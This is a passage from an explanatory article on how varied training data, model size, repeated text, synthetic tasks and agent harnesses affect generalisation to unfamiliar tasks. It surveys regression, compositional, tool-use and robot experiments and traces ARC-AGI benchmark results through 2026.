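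A failure depends more on the model's training data. A model trained from random weights on only two operations gets little evidence that instructions are made of parts that can be combined, whereas a model trained on the web gets many instructions that share parts. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but only after fine-tuning them on the same artificial strings. A model's performance after fine-tuning on narrow data can poorly predict how it handles a problem in its prompt. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the same model reversed almost none of the celebrity facts after plain fine-tuning and nearly all of them when they were in the prompt.

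The prompt doesn't help when a model has to rely on facts from its training. GPT-4's trouble with questions about celebrities' parents resembled the failures on invented facts, so that weakness probably carried over to a large model trained on broad data.

Large models often score above 90% on coding benchmarks, while Voigt and colleagues' own models solved far fewer problems. They suggest that with enough training data, almost any benchmark problem is close to something the model has seen. On this view, broad data lets a model interpolate to more problems without changing how it works. Alternatively, broad data may include enough examples like "star" to make shortcuts fail during training, so that the model learns a different rule. Both explanations predict success on familiar problems, so distinguishing them requires testing models on problems unlike anything in their training data.

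## How more varied data changes what models learn

Branwen's argument for scale is that memorising takes more room as data becomes more varied, until a general rule is the simpler solution. Researchers can test this by controlling how many distinct tasks a small model trains on and checking when it stops relying on stored cases.

### Retrieving old tasks or solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on simple prediction problems. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example had an input x, also eight numbers, and a target y, which was the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, plus some noise. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of one task, and the model predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers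 drew all the training tasks from a set of M tasks fixed in advance, but every example was new.

In statistical theory, the best possible method depends on which tasks can occur. If only the M training tasks can occur, the best method is to average the stored tasks, giving far more weight to those that fit the examples. This is called retrieval in the table below. If w can be any list of normally distributed numbers, the best method is ridge regression, which estimates w directly from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

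Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = −1, and the new task is w = 2. Each example is x = 1, y = 2.

| Examples seen | Estimate of w by retrieval | Estimate of w by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like retrieval, doing as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and they began to beat retrieval on new tasks.

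Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of examples without adding tasks. When the number of tasks was just below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), this made the models less like ridge regression and so worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, it made them better at new tasks, even though the set of training tasks was still limited.

Above the threshold, the models learned a solution with a higher training loss than retrieval would have had. Lack of storage doesn't seem to explain this. The 2¹⁵ tasks contain 262,144 numbers, and the main model had about 1.6 million weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could have stored about 22 bits for each number. The transformers also beat a version of retrieval in which the stored tasks were deliberately blurred, which is how a model that stored the tasks imprecisely might behave. But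 retrieval also takes more computation as the number of tasks grows, because it has to compare every stored task with the prompt.

Adding layers or width to a smaller model raised its threshold, so a bigger model can keep relying on stored tasks for longer when the tasks are limited. This supports Branwen's point that larger models also need varied data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold.

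The threshold rose only modestly as the tasks became more complex, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The space of possible tasks grows much faster, exponentially with the length of the list, so the models did not need examples from every part of it.

### How wide a range of tasks a model needs

In that experiment, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, like an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. They trained each model only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on directions across the whole sphere. On a globe with the fixed direction pointing to the North Pole,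 a 90° limit would cover the northern hemisphere, and a 120° limit would reach 30° south.

Models trained on data from spherical caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap but worse outside it. When the cap was about 120° or wider, they did about equally well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the cap's centre. This threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers and did not change with the number of dimensions. Adding noise to the targets or changing the task to classification raised it to about 135°.

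A cap at the 120° threshold covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The ten-dimensional models extended their skill to tasks very different from any in training, but those tasks made up only about 6% of the whole. The threshold stayed the same while the share covered changed, so it does not seem to depend on that share.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to see how the range of tasks interacts with their number.

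| Training tasks | New tasks inside the range | New tasks outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the range | Poor | Poor |
| Many, from a narrow range | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide range | Good | Good |

Specialising makes good use of narrow data when the prompt contains few examples. Models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on short prompts from their training range, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers.

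Passing the threshold doesn't prepare a model for every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed when tasks were at right angles to all their training tasks, or when the relation between inputs and targets changed.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Many real tasks share parts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. For example, there are 8,008 ways to choose 6 parts out of 16, but 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32, which is about 113 times as many.

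In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) proved that a simple network can cover all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. In their main set of tasks, each part is a matrix of weights. A task adds several of them to form a small network, and the model has to predict that network's output from an input and a description of the task. To come within an error of ε on every task, a model needs at most a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of parts. Storing every combination separately would take exponentially many neurons.

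Experiments showed that training can find such a solution. With 3 parts chosen from 16, the models accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the outputs for unseen combinations, whether the researchers described the tasks in words, by examples or in four other ways. The number of training combinations needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. With enough data, larger models consistently did better, even though they could also memorise more. The contrast with the smaller regression models suggests that added size helps when the training tasks are varied enough, but can otherwise make memorising easier.

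The training tasks still had to include every part, because a model can't learn a part that never appears. Redhardt and colleagues explain that, in this set of tasks, the parts also must not split into groups that never appear together. If parts A to D never occur alongside parts E to H, for example, the training data does not show how the two groups combine.

Results for images are less encouraging. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two attributes, such as colour and shape, but withheld some pairs of values from training. When each attribute had three values and training included two of the three possible pairings for each value, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar pairs, but their accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78% on new pairs.

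Even with four times as many pictures of the same pairs of attribute values, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80%. But this test was close to impossible, because each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, a model can identify colour from shape alone, and adding more such pictures doesn't change that. The test shows that more pictures of the same pairs don't make up for missing pairs, but it provides little evidence about datasets that gain new pairs as they grow.

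The classifiers trained on less than about 10% of the possible pairs did no better than chance on new ones. Those trained on 25% to 75% of the pairs were right 60% to 80% of the time, and those trained on more passed 90% on most of the datasets. Adding pairs also changed the classifiers' internal vectors, so that at high diversity the vector for a red square was close to the sum of a "red" vector and a "square" vector.

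Uselis and colleagues proved that if the vectors add up exactly in this way, and under a further technical condition, two pairs per value are enough to classify every other pair, or 20 of the 100 pairs for ten colours and ten shapes. But learning such a reusable representation took far more varied data than using it. Their networks usually needed more than 75% of the pairs before this structure became strong.

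Large pretrained models had part of this structure. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures, scored above 90% on some attributes but well below that on others. Many plausible descriptions, such as "melted apple", appeared rarely or never even in a dataset of 400 million captioned pictures.

### New phrases and rule-like mechanisms

Earlier language experiments had suggested that transformers could handle a familiar word in a new grammatical position, but not a familiar kind of phrase. In one test, the training sentences contain phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The model then has to translate a sentence with such a phrase as its subject, such as "The pizza in the oven burned", into a logical formula. Some researchers blamed the transformer architecture for failures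 on this kind of test.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) offer another explanation in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. The training sets contained many different words but few ways of building phrases. "A cat" and "the mice" use the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" uses another, so adding nouns does not make the constructions more varied. The researchers added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to two such datasets, and made over a hundred versions of a simpler one. Adding ways to build noun phrases improved performance on the phrase test. Diversity was as closely related to success on new uses of phrases as on new uses of words.

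Performance improved while the architecture stayed the same, which weakens the case for a structural limit. But the evidence comes from small models and artificial languages. Moisio and colleagues also found that incidental details, such as the order of terms in the formula, affected the results.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) looked at what happens inside these models. Each problem shows one example of a pattern, and the model must give the last item of a second example. If the first example is "cup dog dog" (ABB), "sun hat" should be followed by "hat", and if it is "cup dog cup" (ABA), by "sun".

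A model could solve this task by associating particular words with each other, or by representing the roles A and B separately from the words that fill them. To find out which, Li and Webb estimated the model's internal vectors for the two roles and swapped them. They then counted how often the model's answer switched to the one the other pattern would give. This should happen only if the model uses the roles.

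The answer never switched with 50 words, switched 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always switched with 500 or more. Fifty words can form 2,450 ordered pairs and 500 can form 249,500, so learning about particular pairs quickly becomes harder as the number of words grows. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switching rate from 5% to 95%.

Good scores on familiar kinds of problems did not show which method a model had learned. Models trained on data in which each word always played the same role solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping the role vectors had almost no effect. With a small vocabulary, these models failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles.

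The same signs of rule-like processing appeared in plain networks without attention, so they don't depend on the transformer architecture. Models with small vocabularies also developed these signs, but only long after reaching high accuracy. Variety made the rule easier to find, and long training could partly make up for a lack of variety.

### Tool use and robots

Developers now train language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *DIVE* whether more varied training data helps these models use unfamiliar tools. They had a language model run real tools, such as financial data services and gene databases, and then write questions that the results answered. Every question therefore had a checkable answer that the available tools could find. The 373 tools covered general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research.

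Training on these tasks raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, from about 14% to 36% on nine outside benchmarks. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of changing the training data. One kept the total at 12,000 examples but used tools from four fields instead of one. The other used only web-search tasks but increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. Models trained on the varied set consistently did better on the outside benchmarks, with a quarter of the data. Adding web-search examples mainly improved web search, and the larger web-search sets could make performance on other tasks worse.

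Part of this gain came from training on subjects that the benchmarks test. On a benchmark for financial agents, the model's score rose from 2% to 34%, but its training data included financial tools. The smaller gain on software engineering, from 10.8% to 18.3%, is better evidence of transfer because software was not one of the training fields. A similar model trained specifically on software tasks scored 19.5%.

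More varied training data has also helped robots work in unfamiliar settings. In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations of people guiding a robot gripper through everyday tasks. A robot's performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once there were enough demonstrations for each environment or object, adding more helped very little. Robots trained on data that four people gathered in one afternoon succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar settings. Each model learned only one task, so the experiment didn't test transfer to new skills.

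### When variety costs more or doesn't help

Variety can slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of symbols embedded in longer sequences. They varied how many of ten kinds of sequence each fact appeared in, then tested whether the model could recall the fact in the other kinds.

Models took longer to learn facts that appeared in many kinds of sequence. When training was short, intermediate variety gave the best recall in new settings, and high variety gave better recall only after longer training. In some versions, models never learned to use facts confined to very few kinds of sequence in other settings, however long they trained. A developer with a small training budget may therefore do better with moderately varied data.

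The models failed because optimisation did not find weights that worked everywhere, although such weights existed in every case. Behnia and colleagues showed this by taking the layers that convert symbols to and from vectors from a model trained on varied data and reusing them in another model. The rest of that model could then learn a general solution from data with little variety.

Training a model on more fields can also fail to help it with a new one. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an AI agent would succeed at a task, given a record of its actions and their results. The records came from three language models attempting benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis.

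The predictor did better on an unfamiliar agent when it had trained on more agents. The chance that it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one rose from about 80% after training on one other agent to 84% after training on two. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it did no better than an untrained version, whichever benchmarks it had trained on. Training on all three benchmarks together worked about as well as training on each separately.

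This is only weak evidence about agents, because Gill and colleagues trained a predictor of success, not an agent. They also had only three benchmarks, so the predictor could train on at most two before being tested on a new one. In the regression experiments, by contrast, models trained on thousands of tasks before they switched to a general method.

Models also struggle with concepts that are rare in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept appears in the training data of image-and-text models with how well the models handle it without further training. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, much as Voigt and colleagues' success rates did with training compute. Steady gains therefore need exponentially more examples, and a general dataset has to grow enormously before it contains enough examples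 of its rarest concepts.

This finding is compatible with the experiments on combinations, which tested whether a model could recombine parts it had already learned well. A model that has seen very few pictures of a rare bird may not recognise it in any setting. Varied combinations help the model reuse what it knows, but it still needs enough examples of each part. Developers can also collect rare cases deliberately, so the exponential need for data applies mainly to datasets that grow without such selection.

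### How much text there is and how often models can reuse it

Developers can't keep expanding their datasets with new human writing forever. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, training sets would reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more tokens than is optimal for their size. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that web text grows roughly linearly while training computation grows exponentially. Good data is already scarce for code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

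The total of 300 trillion tokens may still be enough for many current models. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, 10²⁶ operations is enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens. Training on all 300 trillion at the same ratio would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 270 times as many. Developers who train small models for longer need more text for the same computation and also discard much of what they collect.

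Training on the same text several times stretches the supply. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, found that up to about four passes are almost as good as fresh text. Their formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

where U is the amount of unique text, r is the number of extra passes and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

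More recent measurements show that the value of repetition depends on how much text a model gets for its size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated text and compared them with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was roughly

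R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of weights. This gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per weight and 10.6 at 300.

Training on repeated text instead of fresh text raises a model's loss more when unique text is scarce. Suppose a model with 200 million weights makes four passes over 4 billion tokens. By Chai and Xiong's fit, its loss will be about 0.003 bits per byte higher than with 16 billion fresh tokens. With four passes over only 400 million tokens, its loss will be about 0.03 bits per byte higher than with the same amount of fresh text.

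The fit also predicts a limit on how large a model is worth training on a fixed amount of text. For 500 million unique tokens, it predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million weights trained for 5.3 passes, and a higher loss with more weights or more passes. The 2023 formula can't describe this increase because it assumes that repeating text never raises the loss.

A different training method can raise that limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied how to get the lowest loss from 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The combined method needed about a fifth as much text as a standard one to reach the same loss. Chai and Xiong used one training method throughout, so the limit they found partly reflects that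 choice. Both studies used small models, so the exact numbers may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

However, repeating text doesn't add new tasks or combinations. In the regression experiments, more training on too few tasks made models worse at new ones. Repetition can therefore lower a model's average loss without adding the variety that leads it to learn a general rule.

### What synthetic data and practice environments add

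Other kinds of data can supply some of that variety. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that mixing in program code allowed developers to train on about twice as many tokens. Villalobos and colleagues list three more ways to keep making progress once human text runs short: text written by models, transfer from subjects with plentiful data, and more efficient learning. Lampinen and colleagues largely overcame the reversal curse by having models restate known facts in new forms.

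Models tend to return to common topics when they generate tasks, which limits how varied the tasks are. To counter this, Chen and colleagues started each task from one of about 5,000 specific names or terms in its field and gave the model a random selection of tools. When they kept the tools within finance and varied only the selection, performance on outside benchmarks soon levelled off. Adding tools from new fields kept performance rising for longer.

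The supply of useful tasks also depends on what existing models can solve. Chen and colleagues had a larger, stronger model attempt 114,000 generated tasks, then trained a smaller model on 48,000 solutions that reached the correct answer. The smaller model therefore learned partly by copying the larger one, and its training data included no worked solutions to the tasks the larger model had failed.

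Reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond copying examples by practising tasks itself. This raised the average score by 4.6 points when the training tasks came from one field and by 5.6 points when they came from four, so practice helped slightly more with varied tasks. But a model can't learn from tasks it always fails, because it gets no reward, and it has nothing left to improve on tasks it always solves. Chen and colleagues therefore let the model try each of 38,000 tasks eight times and chose 3,200 from those it had solved between one and five times. A practice environment can generate tasks indefinitely, but only some of them are usefully difficult at any given stage of training.

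## Whether larger models do better on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the experiments on varied data trained small models on data the researchers had made themselves. To find out how large models handle unfamiliar tasks, some researchers compare models that differ only in size, and others write new problems that no training set should contain.

### GPT-3 and the first comparisons by size

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of text, so any difference in their performance reflects size and the extra computation a larger model needs per token. The researchers put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and asked for the next answer.

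The largest version of GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. The version with 13 billion weights solved about half of the two-digit additions and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the largest version can't have memorized most of its answers.

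In another test, the model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model that also reads only from left to right, later beat chance on the same test. It has 540 billion weights and was trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. GPT-3's failure was therefore at least partly due to its smaller scale.

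### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases like three-digit addition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of the smaller models, which stayed near zero or at chance.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a five-digit answer might count only if all five digits are right.

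| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left-hand column could rise steadily with model size while the right-hand column seems to jump suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

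Scoring doesn't explain every jump in performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. Whether or not scoring causes the jump, a score that stays at zero across several model sizes is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

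### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest in 2022 for tasks on which larger models do worse, and published eleven of them. In one task, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models have learned the proverb better, so they are more likely to write "fonder". The cause resembles the one McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, where GPT-4's tendency to produce likely text could outweigh the task it had been given.

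Wei and colleagues soon retested the eleven tasks on models up to the size of PaLM, which was trained with five times as much computation as the contest's largest models. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again. The researchers suggested that these six tasks contain an easier, misleading task, which medium-sized models learn to do and the largest learn to ignore. GPT-4 later scored 100% on one of the eleven tasks, judging whether a bet was wise given its odds, regardless of how it turned out.

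### What an ARC puzzle asks for

François Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to measure the ability to work out a new rule from a few examples, which he thought larger models and more data would not provide. Here is a much simplified puzzle of the same kind, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 3 0 | 3 3 3 3 0 |
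| Example 2 | 0 7 0 7 0 | 0 7 7 7 0 |
| Test | 5 0 0 0 5 | ? |

The rule is to fill the gap between two matching cells, so the answer is 5 5 5 5 5. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver must get every output cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Solving them takes no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

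For years, larger language models did little better on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. According to Chollet, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up pretraining enormously in between. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the competition that Chollet co-founded, acknowledges that basic brute-force program search could have reached 49% as early as 2020, so the test was easier in one respect than the language models' scores suggest.

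Two methods broke the pattern in 2024. The first, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers, and it reached 53.5% on the private test set. The second was reinforcement learning with long written reasoning. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, although OpenAI had trained it on most of ARC's public training puzzles. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so better next-token prediction does not explain the difference in their scores.

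The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, drew a stronger conclusion from this history. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the failures of base models to their being "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval". The low scores don't establish that, because a model that answers without written steps could also fail because it has far fewer sequential steps to work with. Gray's transformers also went beyond interpolation without any adjustment at test time. The scores do show that larger base models gained very little on these puzzles while other changes brought large gains.

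### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the earlier test's format but used rules that interact or apply in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. A system from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. The winner of that year's competition, which limits entrants to modest hardware, scored 24% with a model of 4 billion weights.

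A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which the foundation released on 4 December. Three other teams also passed the 85% target on the private puzzles. All the winning systems run offline.

The foundation suspects that part of the progress on its first two tests comes from training on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning, perhaps millions of times. After that much practice, a new puzzle of the same kind is no longer very unfamiliar. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The trace shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data, but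 not how much of its score depended on having seen it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who gets through a level by luck will probably get stuck soon after.

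The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a cap for levels finished much faster than people finish them. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more. Thinking is free, as are any tools that don't act on the game.

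The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. The private games are harder and were designed to use different mechanics, so only scores on those are strong evidence of how models handle unfamiliar tasks. At launch the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

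### What the models were allowed to remember

GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play simple games, which surprised its developers because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the software around the model. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move from brief notes and whatever messages remained.

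OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The weights did not change, so the model must already have had much of the ability it seemed to lack, judging by the official score.

Chollet accepted part of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided the developer discloses the settings and the cost.

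The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the model's visible replies. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
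| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. A likely reason is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, and the harness keeps that reply but discards any private reasoning done at low effort. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. Remembering earlier work helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

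Widely shared comparisons set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months. But the standard harness is an odd measure of what a model can learn, because the model can't keep its thoughts from one move to the next, while a human tester can.

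With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people. Astra took notes on the rules, its plans and the position of each control in a compact shorthand it had made up for the games.

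Newer models have done better still with the standard harness. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%.

### How the competition systems work

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on unseen games. It had led at the midpoint with The Duck, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper prize with a related idea. Their system stores all of the model's observations and actions and lets the model search that record with code.

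*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. For the puzzles, several independent agents write programs that turn each input into its output and test them on the examples. A further agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which remain available when the conversation gets too long. The system never trains on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its context and its files.

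This system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Its model has 176 billion weights. To run it on four modest graphics cards, the entrants removed some of its experts and stored others at three bits per weight. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together rather than any single component.

Much smaller systems also did surprisingly well on the puzzles. One model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving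 is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that searches for short rules and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles.

The designers of these systems chose methods to suit ARC puzzles, although Case and Danger also adapted their program to rediscover known differential equations from measurements over time. The results still show that a system can work out new rules from a few examples without being very large or trained on internet text. Size seems to matter more when one model has to handle puzzles, games, mathematics and code without being redesigned for each.

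### Which change produced the gain

Between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, developers changed model size, training data, reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and the harness, often all at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A newer model's higher score is therefore weak evidence about which change helped, though some comparisons hold enough of these factors fixed to provide stronger evidence.

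Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested two models on the 25 public games at two levels of reasoning effort, using four versions of a coding harness. In the simplest version, the model was asked to keep a written description of how the game works. In the most elaborate, it was asked to write the game's rules as a program, simplify that program repeatedly, and check that the program reproduced every frame seen so far. The table shows scores averaged over the four versions.

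| | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.5% | 72.5% |

Switching to the newer model added about 24 points at either level of effort, and raising the effort added about 14 points with either model. The elaborate harness always scored highest, but it beat the simple one by only 2 to 13 points and used up to three times as many tokens. Requiring a program without the checks made GPT-5.5 do worse. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, so the smaller differences could be chance. Every version had a shell, Python and a continuous conversation, so the study doesn't measure what a model gains from having them.

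That gain must be large, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the official harness on the semi-private games and between 51% and 75% with Rodionov's harnesses on the public ones. The public games are easier, but this seems to account for only a small part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A better model still raised the score a lot when the harness was good. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the same agent scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

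A few harness results are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. Whenever a model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the game again with a second model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the average even if the second model or setting is no better on average than the first.

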